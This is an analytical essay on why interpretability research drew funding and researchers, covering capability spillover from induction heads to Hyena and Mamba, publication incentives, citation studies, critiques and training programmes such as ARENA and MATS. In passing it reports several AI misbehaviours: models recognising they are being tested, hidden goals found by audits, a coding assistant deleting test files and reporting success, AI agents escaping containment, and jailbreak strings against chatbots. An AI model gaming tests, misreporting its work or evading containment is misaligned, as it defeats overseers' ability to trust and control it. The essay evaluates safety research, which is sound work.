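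Testing other alignment methods is a stronger reason to back some kinds of interpretability than others. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, sparse autoencoders were no better than a direction from a single pair of prompts at suppressing Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested. They did help to show what had changed during training without anyone having to specify in advance what to look for. Neither use required a nearly complete account of the model, so the need to test other methods does little to justify the costly attempt to produce one.

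The case for using interpretability to test other alignment methods is stronger for company teams than for most grants, because outsiders can rarely compare successive versions of an unreleased model, as Anthropic did. Outsiders can study open models, and the UK AI Security Institute funded Cundy and Gleave's work, with additional support from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy. Even companies have simpler options than interpretability, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team calls better training data an extremely strong alternative to using a model's internals in training. The team sees a clearer need for interpretability in testing, because models will probably learn to recognize tests even if they are made more realistic.

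The critic Shah was answering in 2023 accepted the idea of building tools but thought Google DeepMind should put its effort and prestige into technical work that helps governments and companies coordinate. Nanda has a similar view of the balance. In an interview with Robert Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he argued that mechanistic interpretability is probably too popular compared with other alignment research, although the field still needs people.

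## Whether interpretability helps build more powerful AI

Nanda worried that interpretability attracts too many people for the safety benefit it brings. It may also do some harm if it helps companies build more powerful AI, because dangerous systems could then arrive before anyone knows how to control them. Many people in AI safety believed that interpretability gave companies little of this help, which is called capability spillover.

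### Safety relative to capability

The idea behind this worry is differential progress, which means speeding up safety research relative to research that makes AI more powerful. Suppose dangerous AI is 60 months away and a reliable way to control it is 72 months away, a shortfall of 12 months. A funder can choose among three invented programmes:

| Programme | Control arrives sooner by | Dangerous AI arrives sooner by | Shortfall |
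|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 month | 0 months | 11 months |
| B | 10 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| C | 3 months | 5 months | 14 months |

Programme B causes more spillover than A but does far more good, because the funder should care about the difference:

net benefit = months gained on control − months by which dangerous AI comes sooner

Low spillover has no value by itself, since research that achieves nothing also has none.

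Interpretability seemed unlikely to do much to make AI more powerful, because people had mostly improved neural networks by trial and error, without understanding them in detail. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, a 2023 post collecting several researchers' opinions, named only two cases in which interpreting particular networks had led to capability gains. One contributor, Stephen Casper, pointed out that techniques for making a network more interpretable usually make it less capable. Research on human feedback, by contrast, had helped turn language models into popular products. Commenters added that because far fewer people worked on interpretability than on capability, publishing interpretability research should help safety proportionally more than capability.

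Supporters often merge three different claims:

1. Interpretability has had little effect on capability so far.
2. It will have little effect in future.
3. Its benefit to safety exceeds its effect on capability.

A funder needs the third claim. The first is the easiest to check, but it only weakly supports the second. As the 2023 post argues, the more useful interpretability is for safety, the more useful it probably is for capability, so a short list of capability gains may only mean that the tools were too poor to help with either. One contributor wanted to understand language models well enough to write one by hand that performed about as well as GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. He thought alignment needed that level of understanding, but expected it to carry a high risk of massive capability gains.

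Nanda agreed that success would help both safety and capabilities, but considered interpretability far better on balance than most capability research. Even if the two benefits grow in proportion, that balance depends on the ratio between them. If every month of capability spillover comes with three months of progress on control, more interpretability is good however large the spillover becomes, but if the ratio is reversed, even a small amount is harmful. Nobody has measured the ratio, so the debate has relied heavily on one case.

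### From induction heads to Hyena

Most language models are Transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to compare each token in a text with the others. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, from about 4 million for 2,000 tokens to about 4 billion for 64,000. State space models avoid this by keeping a running summary of fixed size. The computation they need grows almost in proportion to length, but in 2022 they were worse than Transformers at predicting language.

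Researchers at Anthropic had found parts of Transformers that they called induction heads. An induction head looks for an earlier appearance of the current token and copies what came next. If a story has mentioned "Anna Kowalski" and the name "Anna" appears again, the head makes "Kowalski" more likely. The researchers argued that this mechanism accounts for most of a Transformer's ability to learn from the text it is given.

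In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues used two small tests of this ability to find out what state space models lacked. In the induction test, a model must recall the token that followed a special marker. In associative recall, it is given a list of pairs followed by a repeated item, such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", and must answer "2". Two existing state space models, S4D and Gated State Spaces, did poorly on the tests, so the team designed a new layer, H3, to pass them.

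| Test | Random guessing | S4D | Gated State Spaces | H3 | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 5% | 35.6% | 6.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Associative recall | 25% | 86.0% | 78.0% | 99.8% | 100% |

The failures pointed to two missing abilities, remembering what followed a particular token and comparing tokens that are far apart. H3 supplies both by combining two state space models with multiplication. In the example, the first model stores the most recent tokens, so the "a" is still available when the layer reads the "2" after it. A multiplication then keeps the "2" in the second model's longer memory because it followed "a". When "a" appears again, another multiplication retrieves the "2".

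The new layer also improved real language modelling. A Transformer with about 125 million parameters had a perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, of 20.6.

| Layer | Alone | With two attention layers added |
|---|---|---|
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

H3 alone closed 3.0 points of the 3.4-point gap between Gated State Spaces and the Transformer. But with two attention layers added to each, Gated State Spaces also beat the Transformer, and H3's lead over that design shrank to 0.2 points. Most of the gain over the Transformer therefore came from combining state space layers with attention, which did not require H3.

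Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), in *Hyena Hierarchy*, extended the tests and designed Hyena, a layer that uses no attention. At 355 million parameters, a Hyena model matched a Transformer while using about a fifth less training computation, but at the smallest size they compared, it saved almost nothing. The layer was 100 times faster than attention on texts of 64,000 tokens, but slower than the best implementation of attention on short ones. The largest language model they trained had fewer than a billion parameters.

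Poli and colleagues wrote in their announcement that the work "would not have been possible without" research on the inner workings of Transformers, earlier long-text models such as H3, and signal-processing methods for building long filters. They credited their breakthrough to the small tests, which took a few minutes to run and ranked designs in the same order as much more expensive training on real text.

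The interpretability finding thus helped researchers diagnose the weakness more than it helped them design the layers. It gave them a reason to believe that a toy recall test would predict performance on language. The layers came from earlier work on state space models and on forms of attention that need less computation, and people had studied networks with toy tasks long before anyone described an induction head. Someone would probably have found the same weakness without the interpretability finding, perhaps somewhat later.

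### What became of the new designs

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* presented H3 and Hyena as the first real example of interpretability helping to build more powerful AI, a worry that had been mostly theoretical. But it expected neither to bring advanced AI much closer. The first reply in its comments said that researchers had credited interpretability with capability gains before, but that none of those gains had reached the best models or survived as models grew.

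That reply is much less convincing now. Mamba, a later state space model whose designers also cited induction heads, matched the training efficiency of modern Transformers and needed much less computation to generate text. A researcher who had argued alongside Nanda that such advances were extremely unlikely to improve the best models then said the argument had become substantially weaker. He still gave interpretability only a small share of the credit for Mamba, because its designers had not used the original tests for induction heads.

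Companies and open research groups have since built larger models with similar designs. Together AI, which had supplied computing power for Hyena, combined parts of Hyena and Transformers in a 7-billion-parameter model and reported better quality than Transformers for the same training computation. A team that included Hyena's first author also turned the small tests into a general method for designing architectures, and its best designs were again mixtures. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* reports that mixed models now beat pure Transformers on benchmarks and long texts.

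It is hard to say how much of this began with induction heads. Researchers later found that H3 and Hyena failed at associative recall, which they had been designed to do, though both had passed other versions of the task. Transformers and a newer state space model called Based succeeded, and both used induction heads. The layers that the finding first inspired have therefore not held up well. The tests that need little compute have lasted better, and so has the practice of mixing layers, which owes less to interpretability. It is still defensible to say that interpretability has had little effect on AI capabilities so far, but not that it has had no lasting effect.

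### The field's own list of improvements

People who defend interpretability against the opposite charge, that it is useless, have an incentive to lengthen the list of capability gains. Potts (2025) does this in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised. His earliest example is from 2013, when researchers used a new way of seeing what an image network responded to and found the best classifier of the time. He credits research on induction heads with better state space models, and the study of attention with numerous fundamental improvements. He also includes better ways of representing each token's position in a text, which helped make today's very long inputs possible.

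Potts's list is so long partly because he defines interpretability broadly, including the informal, intuition-guided analysis that most AI developers do every day. Under that definition, spillover is large and goes back more than a decade. If interpretability means only reverse engineering a network's algorithms, spillover is small, but there are also few proven safety benefits. Supporters can use either definition, but the comparison is unfair if they count benefits under the broad one and harm under the narrow one.

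Citations may understate how much interpretability contributes to more powerful AI. One interpretability technique reads a model's provisional guess at the next word from its middle layers. Engineers have used a very similar method to make models faster by letting them stop early once the guess has settled. They did not cite the interpretability work, though they may have found the idea independently. Papers can also overstate the influence by acknowledging interpretability work out of politeness.

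Potts was much less confident about safety, where he wrote that he still had no success story. He gave the example of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became extremely flattering towards its users. People noticed the problem in its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as is publicly known, the fix didn't require finding a circuit inside the model. His advice to the field included seeking more concrete wins in improving models and diversifying "away from AI safety".

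This defence is awkward for a safety funder because it answers the charge that interpretability is useless with the evidence that a critic of spillover would want. Anthropic's audits the following year partly fill the gap on the safety side, but they also show how hard the two kinds of benefit are to separate. Anthropic sometimes fixed problems in Claude Mythos Preview's training that it found by monitoring the model's features. A coding assistant that no longer deletes test files and then reports success is both safer and a better product.

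Amodei makes both a safety case and a commercial case for interpretability, and the commercial case extends beyond mortgage lending. Companies can't use AI for some high-stakes financial and safety-critical work because nobody can set firm limits on its mistakes. In biology, models predict DNA and protein sequences from patterns that people struggle to understand, and interpretability has begun to reveal some of these patterns. Amodei says Anthropic will use interpretability to gain "a unique advantage", and tells competitors who dislike this to invest in interpretability too.

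None of these uses requires a more powerful model. A bank that can explain its decisions is allowed to use an existing model. But the fees it pays the AI company can fund training the next one. Whether this counts as spillover depends on how much the extra revenue speeds up development, which may be very little at a company already raising as much money as it can spend. The revenue effect does not depend on interpretability producing technical insight, so a funder cannot assess it from evidence about architectures.

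### Whether commercial value explains the support

*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* uses this tension to explain why interpretability grew. At its peak, the space race took 4.4% of the US federal budget, and landing a rocket on a chosen part of the moon needs much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. The post suggests that, similarly, interpretability researchers believe they are working purely on safety while companies get tools for finding inefficiencies in their models. Its main evidence is a sentence from *Hyena Hierarchy* suggesting that designs tested in this way may form the basis of efficient large models.

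Hyena is a poor example of a funder benefiting from the research it pays for, as a government does when it funds rockets and gets missiles. Anthropic paid for the research on induction heads, but the people who used it to design Hyena worked at Stanford University and Mila, a research institute in Montreal, with money mostly from US government agencies and other companies. They could use the finding because Anthropic had published it. A company that valued the work mainly as a source of technical advantage would have tried to prevent that. Anthropic had also made interpretability central to its plans when it was founded, well before H3 appeared. The founders could still have foreseen such uses, given examples like the 2013 image classifier, but there is no sign that they chose interpretability for that reason.

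In the comments, one critic of the analogy doubted that interpretability gets much more funding because it is a good commercial bet. Drawing on personal experience but declining to justify the estimate, the critic guessed that the direct commercial case accounts for less than half of the support for company safety staff who work on preventing AI takeover. Others thought the commercial benefit was real but came from training people who could later do ordinary engineering. The post's author later acknowledged this and other explanations but still thought interpretability had strong potential to make AI more capable.

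Two commenters on the 2023 post, both guessing from outside Anthropic, had a similar argument. One believed that Anthropic's interpretability team was under pressure to produce insights useful to the rest of the company. The other thought the team probably chose its research with almost complete autonomy, and that any influence came through hiring and company culture.

Other critics have argued that spillover makes interpretability harmful whatever its backers intended. Far more people work on capability than on safety, and capability is easier to improve because developers can measure it, while there is no agreed measure of safety. A discovery equally useful to both will therefore advance capability more. As trial and error on large models gets more expensive, developers will also have more reason to look for ideas in interpretability, and Hyena's few-minute tests suggest how that could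 work.

A good reply to the first part of this argument is that if there are already many easy ways to improve capability, one more adds little, whereas if nobody has a reliable way to make AI safe, a single workable one could be extremely valuable. How badly each side needs the discovery then matters more than how many people work on each side. One commentator quoted under the 2023 post would accept AI arriving six months sooner if developers everywhere could look inside their models fairly easily and did so. The argument about the rising cost of trial and error is harder to answer because it concerns the future.

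Research that helps people steer an AI is generally more likely to contribute to more powerful AI than research that only shows what the AI is thinking. Customers pay for steering, whereas an auditor who finds a hidden goal can stop a model's release without being able to remove the goal. Some critics also propose nearly the opposite rule, that research is dangerous if it gives a clearer picture of an AI's thinking without a reliable way to change it, and less dangerous if it helps people steer the AI. A tool that only observes can still do harm by making a company too confident in a model, but that doesn't make the model more powerful.

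### Which backers acted on it

The argument that interpretability does little to help build more powerful AI was probably not what first persuaded philanthropies. Olah's case to Open Philanthropy in 2021 relied on the prospect of finding unknown faults and eventually understanding whole networks. The detailed public defence of that argument came two years later, partly prompted by worry about H3, after Open Philanthropy had chosen the recipients from its 2021 call. A grantmaker may have had the argument in mind earlier, since differential progress was a familiar idea, but people mainly used it in public to answer an objection.

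The 2023 post recommended showing risky results to a few trusted people first. Another contributor, Nate Soares, wanted a large community that shared its findings only among members who promised not to use them for capability. Open Philanthropy instead helped pay for courses and mentoring, which spread the methods widely. That choice doesn't show whether the funder had concluded that spillover into capability was low or had hardly considered the question.

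The commercial uses of interpretability attracted companies by 2025 at the latest, when Amodei said so. The same can't be said of architectural gains, since Anthropic made the finding behind the best-known ones freely available. The investors who put $50 million into Goodfire in one round presumably expected interpretability to improve products, so low spillover in the broad sense would have been bad for them.

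Governments had little reason to want low spillover either. The NSF is paying for a platform meant to let many researchers study large models, and the memo for the Federation of American Scientists promotes interpretability as a route to US technological leadership. A philanthropy worried about catastrophe and a government that wants its industry to lead can both support the same project, but the philanthropy has to hope the project will help industry less than the government expects.

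## Publishable results and scientific prestige

University researchers need papers to get hired and promoted, so they tend to choose subjects that yield papers. Interpretability does, and it has also won its researchers a lot of admiration from other scientists and the press. A backer can enjoy the papers and the admiration even if AI becomes no safer. But they may also be signs that the research is sound, which would make them good reasons to give a grant.

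### What makes interpretability easy to publish

Interpretability is easy to publish on because it breaks into many separate questions, and work on each one usually finds something. It also helps that the findings often look striking, that established conferences welcome them, and that disclosing them is fairly safe, though that may change.

Researchers can study interpretability questions separately because a network has so many parts. In 2021 they had yet to explain most of the neurons in InceptionV1, and each of these neurons was a possible project. In Open Philanthropy's call for proposals that year, Olah encouraged work on this scale, preferring a rigorous account of a narrow part of a model to a looser account of the whole. He also proposed a "comparative anatomy" of networks, so a feature already explained in one model could lead to another paper about a second model.

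Olah called the study of new features and circuits "comparatively low research risk", which matters a lot to a doctoral student. If a student has time for three projects, each with an 80% chance of giving a publishable result, the chance of finishing with nothing publishable is less than 1%. It rises to 51% if each project has only a 20% chance, as might happen in a more speculative subject.

Such reliability could mean that networks are full of structure to describe, or that the methods find structure whether or not it is there. Olah warned that interpretability could become "untethered" from what really happens in the model. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a language model with random weights, which had therefore learned nothing. Several directions in its activations still correlated with whether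 the review was positive, and a probe could predict this better than chance.

Part of the explanation is luck. Anyone who tests 1,000 meaningless directions at the usual 5% threshold will find about 50 that pass. A random network also preserves some information about its input words, so a probe can learn that "awful" goes with bad reviews. Méloux and colleagues cite similar results for sparse autoencoders and circuits. Their title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning study in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons, so it found parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

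Early interpretability research also benefited from the vivid, dreamlike images in its articles, which showed what individual neurons respond to. Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher and one of the field's main critics, pointed out that the cover of one well-known article showed unusually clear images. Typical images from the deep layers of a similar network are much harder to describe.

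Interpretability researchers could publish their work at established conferences and in journals. The two leading conferences on language processing, ACL and EMNLP, have had a track for interpretability and analysis since 2020, and the number of papers in it grew from 90 that year to 160 in 2023. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), whose many contributors include people from MIT, Harvard and Goodfire, appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.

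Delaney and colleagues consider mechanistic interpretability "relatively unproblematic to publish", though this may be true only while the tools are weak. One critic argued in 2023 that once interpretability becomes really useful, the risk of capability spillover will make it too dangerous to publish.

Delaney and colleagues also suggest that universities may be particularly well suited to interpretability, partly because it leads to papers and so fits academic incentives. A grant can produce more research in a laboratory where everyone already wants to do the work, but more of that research would have happened without the grant. If the laboratory would have written eight of its ten papers anyway, the grant paid for two. Delaney and colleagues named three approaches that might progress slowly without outside money: safety by design, the safety of multiple interacting AI systems, and the building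 of deliberately flawed models for study. They did not include interpretability because companies were already publishing plenty of it.

### Distill, brain scans and the press

Much of the field's early prestige came from Distill, the online journal that Olah helped found and that published the Circuits articles. Several of the articles included code that let readers reproduce the results. Even a harsh critic of interpretability called Distill's articles a great pleasure to read, though the same critic suspected that they had drawn people into machine learning who then worked on making AI more powerful.

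Interpretability research also gained prestige from comparisons with biology. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) compares the shift from testing a model's outputs to studying its internals with the history of psychology, which treated the mind as a black box until neuroscience made it possible to look inside. Amodei hopes for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, an image that politicians can understand without knowing what a sparse autoencoder is. AI Frontiers quoted the phrase when it contrasted his optimism with Google DeepMind's retreat.

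Some people also treat the comparison as a research plan. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook argue that explaining a network piece by piece does not show how it works as a whole, and that safety requires knowing this. They want AI researchers to borrow the coordinated strategies that life scientists use to work out how an organism functions. Brain scanning is a less flattering model, since scans analyzed without correcting for multiple comparisons once appeared to show brain activity in a dead salmon. Different teams of neuroscientists have also reached different results from the same scans, as have different teams using autoencoders to map the same language model.

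Wider recognition came in January 2026, when MIT Technology Review (2026) included mechanistic interpretability in its annual list of ten breakthrough technologies. In October the magazine covered Cammarata's blog post about cats, cars and V shapes. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of the coverage, one researcher called the post a major moment in scientific history and another called it the most important AI paper of the year. The 26,000-word post had not been peer reviewed. The reception was partly due to timing, since companies' AI agents had escaped containment that summer and the industry badly wanted better ways to monitor them.

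This recognition came years after Anthropic, Open Philanthropy and Google DeepMind chose to back interpretability, so it cannot explain those choices, although it may help explain later funding. Distill's reputation came early enough to have influenced the original choices.

### How much other researchers use the work

Prestige means more if other researchers use the work. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) examined whether researchers in natural language processing use interpretability work. They collected all ACL and EMNLP papers from 2018 to 2023, the papers these cited, and the papers that cited them, for a total of 185,384. They trained a classifier to sort the papers by subject and surveyed 138 people in the field, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability.

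A few famous papers can distort an average, so they asked instead how likely a random interpretability paper was to have more citations than a random paper on another subject from the same year. Anything over 50% favours interpretability. These are some of the results for 2023:

| Other subject | Chance that the interpretability paper has more citations |
|---|---|
| Syntax | 73.9% |
| Machine translation | 57.1% |
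| Question answering | 50.2% |
| Ethics | 45.8% |
| Large language models | 29.1% |

Only ethics and large language models did better than interpretability. Most of its citations came from papers on other subjects, which was typical of the field.

Of the 138 people surveyed, 133 considered interpretability research important, and 60% of those outside the field said it had given them research ideas. Most thought progress over the previous five years would have been slower without it, but not impossible. People who worked on interpretability rated its contribution lower than outsiders did. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that insiders may know the work better, or that outsiders may read only the best of it.

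Interpretability's influence on what people build is less clear. Of the 50 most cited papers on other subjects, 28 did not draw heavily on any interpretability paper, and Mosbach and colleagues conclude that interpretability probably did not drive this work. They then looked at 456 papers that drew heavily on one of the ten most cited interpretability papers. Over 33% of those on other subjects proposed a new method, so the findings are used, though mostly in less famous work. Nearly a third of the people surveyed thought interpretability was unimportant for engineering large language models, while 72% thought it was very important for work on bias.

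These numbers are weaker evidence about mechanistic interpretability than they seem. Mosbach and colleagues counted any paper that aimed at a deeper understanding of how language systems behave, including papers that didn't examine a system's internals. Some of the influential papers they mention present datasets for measuring stereotypes. They also left out the machine learning conferences, and the forums and company websites where a lot of mechanistic work appears. People who think interpretability is a waste of time were probably also less likely to fill in a survey about it.

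Still, the study is decent evidence that the broader subject earned its reputation among language researchers. It influenced their thinking more than what they built, and the study doesn't measure whether it made AI safer. Some respondents objected to judging the work by its usefulness at all. One wrote, "It's cool! That's enough for me." That is a good reason to do science, but a foundation that wants to prevent a catastrophe needs a different reason to fund it.

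### Graded on its own curve

In February 2023 Casper began *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, twelve posts about the gap between the amount of interpretability research and its use on real problems. The second post, *EIS II*, tells a parable based on a Google image system that labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015. Alice, a brilliant interpretability researcher, finds the neurons and weights that seem responsible and writes a paper with five kinds of evidence for her account. Editing the model as her account suggests causes new mistakes. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, notices that the training data contains very few Black people and suggests adding more, which mostly fixes the problem.

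Casper argued that nobody should prefer a method because it is difficult or interesting, and that different methods should be held to the same standard. Casper also complained that researchers kept explaining how networks do tasks that a person could program by hand. Such tasks make the explanation easier to find, but people use neural networks for tasks that nobody knows how to program.

In 2023 researchers found strings of text that made leading chatbots ignore their safety training, and they did it without interpreting the models' internals. Another critic suspected that the AI safety community would have been far more excited if interpretability researchers had found the same strings by studying circuits. Nobody can check this, but a useful way to notice such a double standard is to ask whether an exciting result would seem as exciting if a different method had produced it.

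The dreamlike pictures of neurons are a good example. To make one, a researcher starts with random noise and adjusts it step by step until the neuron responds as strongly as possible. A much simpler method is to search a collection of photographs for the ones the neuron responds to most. In 2020 Borowski and colleagues found that these photographs helped people predict a neuron's response better than the dreamlike pictures did.

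The best reply is that the two methods can reveal different things. Two neurons might respond to the same photographs of dogs, while the generated pictures show that one responds to snouts and the other to fur. Casper accepted that the pictures could add something to the photographs, but wanted researchers to measure how much. Sparse autoencoders can be defended in a similar way. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda reports that they did worse than simpler tools on known concepts but were good at suggesting explanations that nobody had expected. Bob was lucky that the first place he looked was the right one, so a fair comparison also has to test how well each method suggests unexpected explanations.

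A young science arguably deserves some leniency too. Casper agreed that exploratory work was valuable, but thought it took up too much of the field's effort and that researchers should say plainly when they were exploring. He later praised a study that needed no such leniency, in which Schut and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to skilled players, who found them useful. It is hard to see how anyone would have done this just by watching the program play. Even so, Casper ranked usefulness one step below a demonstrated net benefit to safety, which he thought no interpretability research had yet achieved.

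The objection has weakened since Casper first made it. Google DeepMind has since compared autoencoders with ordinary probes, and AuditBench has compared internal tools with plain conversation. In both cases, interpretability researchers helped set a common standard and published the result when their own tools performed worse.

### Publication as a quality check and as a reward

Most programme officers cannot tell whether a claimed circuit is real, but peer reviewers might be able to. A funder who wants papers for that check has a strategic reason, because a false explanation will not make a model safer. A funder who wants papers to list in an annual report is acting for convenience, and the same paper will satisfy both funders.

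The number of papers a conference publishes doesn't show whether its reviewers chose them carefully or went by appearances. Suppose researchers submit 100 explanations and half of them are right. Careful reviewers might accept 40 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones, while reviewers who go by appearances might accept 25 of each. The conference publishes 50 papers either way, but 80% are right in the first case and 50% in the second.

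Rerunning the analyses in a sample of accepted papers and a sample of rejected ones could help show whether accepted findings are more reliable. Méloux and colleagues propose repeating each analysis on a copy of the network with random weights, and believing a finding only if the trained network gives a clearly stronger result. When they did this for probes, some findings disappeared and many of the others shrank. They call this test a very low bar. If accepted findings passed it no more often than rejected ones, acceptance would give funders very little evidence about what is true.

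After psychologists discovered how many of their published results were false, some of their journals began accepting studies based on their plans, before anyone knew the results. This gets dull and negative findings published, so it should appeal more to backers who value publication as a check on research than to those who want something impressive to show.

Peer reviewers could also confirm that a finding was true without considering whether it was useful. Nanda says it is very easy to fool yourself in research, and that he learned little in the first half of 2024, when his team was trying to improve its autoencoders' scores. The team now tries to follow its curiosity for only about two weeks before looking for an objective task that would show whether it has found anything true and useful. Company teams need some check of this kind because they often publish on their own websites without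 needing an outside reviewer's approval.

There is some evidence that Open Philanthropy cared about more than papers, since Olah's requirements for the 2021 call concerned the methods and did not mention publication. But a funder may reward something other than what it asks for, so renewals would be better evidence. If one grantee published an admired paper that later failed the random-network test, and another carefully showed that a popular method does not work, a funder using publication as a check on the research would more readily renew the second grant. Nobody has compiled the grant records that would show how often this happens.

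## Why newcomers with little computing power could join

A student who wants to publish on interpretability can start with a laptop, because anyone can download a small trained model and study it. Most students can't do research that requires training large models. Many newcomers chose interpretability partly because it needed little computing power, and partly because free software, courses, lists of unsolved problems and mentors were already available.

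### A first project, step by step

Many beginners start with GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with about 124 million parameters. TransformerLens, a free software library, lets them read or overwrite the model's activations while it runs. They then pick one behaviour that is simple enough to measure, such as how the model finishes this sentence:

*When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to*

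GPT-2 small usually continues with "Mary". A beginner could look for the parts responsible as follows, with invented numbers:

1. Choose a score. The model gives every possible next token a number, which is higher for likelier tokens. Subtract the number for "John" from the number for "Mary". Suppose the result is 3.
2. Write a second sentence with the opposite answer. If Mary gives the drink, the model should prefer "John", and the score might be −3.
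3. Run the model on the first sentence and save its activations.
4. Run it on the second sentence, but replace the output of one attention head with the saved output from the first. Attention heads are the units that compare tokens, and GPT-2 small has 144 of them. Record the new score, then do the same for every other head.
5. Repeat all this with 100 pairs of sentences that use different names.

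The result for each head is

share restored = (score with the replacement − score without it) ÷ (score on the first sentence − score on the second)

If replacing one head's output raises the score from −3 to −1.5, that head restores 1.5 ÷ 6, or 25%, of the difference. A head that raises it only to −2.9 restores less than 2% and probably matters little here. Unlike probing, this method tests causation, but it doesn't show what an important head does. To find out, the beginner has to look at which words the head responds to, form a hypothesis and test it, for example by switching the head off.

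Researchers published a detailed account of this circuit in 2022. The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), a four- to five-week course in London, now includes the exercise in its curriculum.

### What the project costs

Running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and training takes about six. With sentences of 15 tokens, the test above needs roughly

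2 × 124 million × 15 tokens × 144 heads × 100 pairs ≈ 5 × 10¹³ operations

The estimates below assume a rented chip that does 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour.

| Project | Operations | Chip time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing every head in GPT-2 small | 5 × 10¹³ | Half a second | Under 1 cent |
| The same test on a 70-billion-parameter model with 5,120 heads | 1 × 10¹⁸ | 3 hours | $6 |
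| Training GPT-2 small on 10 billion tokens | 7 × 10¹⁸ | 21 hours | $41 |
| Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens | 8 × 10²² | 233,000 hours | $470,000 |

Short experiments use a chip inefficiently, so the first figure is too low, but even if the test took a thousand times as long, it would cost only about 30 cents. The larger model is hard to study even at $6, because its weights alone take up about 140 gigabytes of memory, far more than a laptop has. Shared infrastructure can help. The platform that the NSF is funding at Northeastern University lets many researchers send experiments to the same copy of a large model.

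Nanda made the same comparison on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Antoine Buteau's *Lessons from Neel Nanda* quotes him as saying that interpretability needs unusually little computing power compared with much frontier capabilities research, because it doesn't require training language models. This applies to projects that study one behaviour, but not to attempts to list all of a large model's features.

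Low demands on computing power and time also don't explain why newcomers preferred interpretability to some other safety research. Anyone can test a chatbot for dangerous behaviour by sending it prompts, which takes little computing power and no access to its weights. ARENA's participants in 2026 estimated that learning the material from its evaluations week on their own would have taken 1.3 weeks, against 2.4 weeks for the interpretability week. Yet 9 of the 26 named interpretability as their favourite part of the course, and only one named evaluations. Several found the evaluation exercises less polished and wanted quicker feedback on whether they were on the right track. Better exercises may therefore have attracted people more than low demands on computing power and time did.

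### Guides, courses and mentors

Nanda produced much of the early teaching material. In *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, he apologised for linking mostly to his own resources, explaining that few other people were making any. He also published a list of 200 open problems, so that beginners who had finished the exercises did not have to come up with a research question. He has more recently advised beginners to spend at most a month on the basics, then do projects of one to five days before attempting longer ones.

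In the winter of 2022–23, Redwood Research ran REMIX, a programme in Berkeley where newcomers worked in parallel to explain many behaviours of small models. They tested their explanations with Redwood's own method.

The mentoring programme MATS offered a longer route, with a stipend and about ten weeks of research under an experienced mentor. Nanda asked his applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability and show their progress. Because such a problem needs little equipment, he could judge applicants by their research before admitting them. He has worked with about 60 MATS scholars, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*.

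### The rush of 2023

By June 2023, some people thought interpretability was attracting too many newcomers. One critic counted 14 interpretability projects among the 16 final projects at that summer's ARENA course. Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew 3.12 times as many participants as its other hackathons. The critic admitted steering too many students towards the subject, and worried about those who trained for the most competitive MATS places, didn't get in and lost heart.

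The organiser of that ARENA course replied that the final projects were meant to teach engineering and group work, not to produce safety researchers or impressive results. ARENA had not pushed participants to choose a safety topic. Many chose interpretability because they had spent a lot of time around people doing interesting work on it. ARENA's stated goals put machine learning skills first, which supports the organiser's account of what the projects were for.

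The reply is a good answer to the charge that 14 projects meant 14 careers in interpretability. It also suggests that people chose the subject partly because of those they spent time with, which is a poor way to judge what reduces risk. The organiser later joined Nanda's group at MATS. One researcher who strongly disagreed with the critic's case against interpretability still accepted that, given these numbers, people were probably giving the subject too much weight.

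### The mix of topics since then

In the winter of 2023–24, 52% of MATS scholars' presentations involved interpretability, and 37% involved mechanistic interpretability. MATS similarly decided that mechanistic interpretability was over-represented in its programme and planned to move places to evaluations, control and scalable oversight.

| MATS programme | What the share measures | Interpretability |
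|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | Scholars' presentations | 52% |
| Winter 2024–25 | People applying to be mentors | 28% |
| Winter 2024–25 | Accepted mentors | 18% |
| Winter 2024–25 | Scholars | 23% |
| Summer 2026 | Empirical research groups | 24% |

The fall from 52% to 23% is only approximate, because the two figures measure different things, but it was deliberate. In the winter of 2024–25, MATS accepted 7 of the 24 interpretability researchers who applied to be mentors, compared with 11 of 18 in oversight and control. If it had accepted mentors in proportion to applications, interpretability would have been its largest subject. Half of MATS's 12 advisers worked on interpretability, so hostility to the subject probably doesn't explain the lower acceptance rate.

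For summer 2026, MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* puts 8 of the 34 empirical groups under interpretability, 11 under dangerous capability evaluations and 13 under control and oversight, with one group counted twice. The total excludes Nanda's group, which selects its members separately. Interpretability was no longer unusually popular, with 604 applicants compared with 699 for evaluations and 627 for control and oversight. It was the hardest of the three to enter, as its mentors shortlisted only 6.8% of applicants, and a high mathematics score best predicted success.

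ARENA now gives interpretability one of its four taught weeks, alongside the basics of neural networks, reinforcement learning and evaluations. In 2026 ARENA added material on control and alignment science. One participant asked whether it should reduce the emphasis on mechanistic interpretability because the industry's priorities had shifted. Participants most often asked ARENA to add coding with AI agents, red-teaming, scalable oversight and more material on control.

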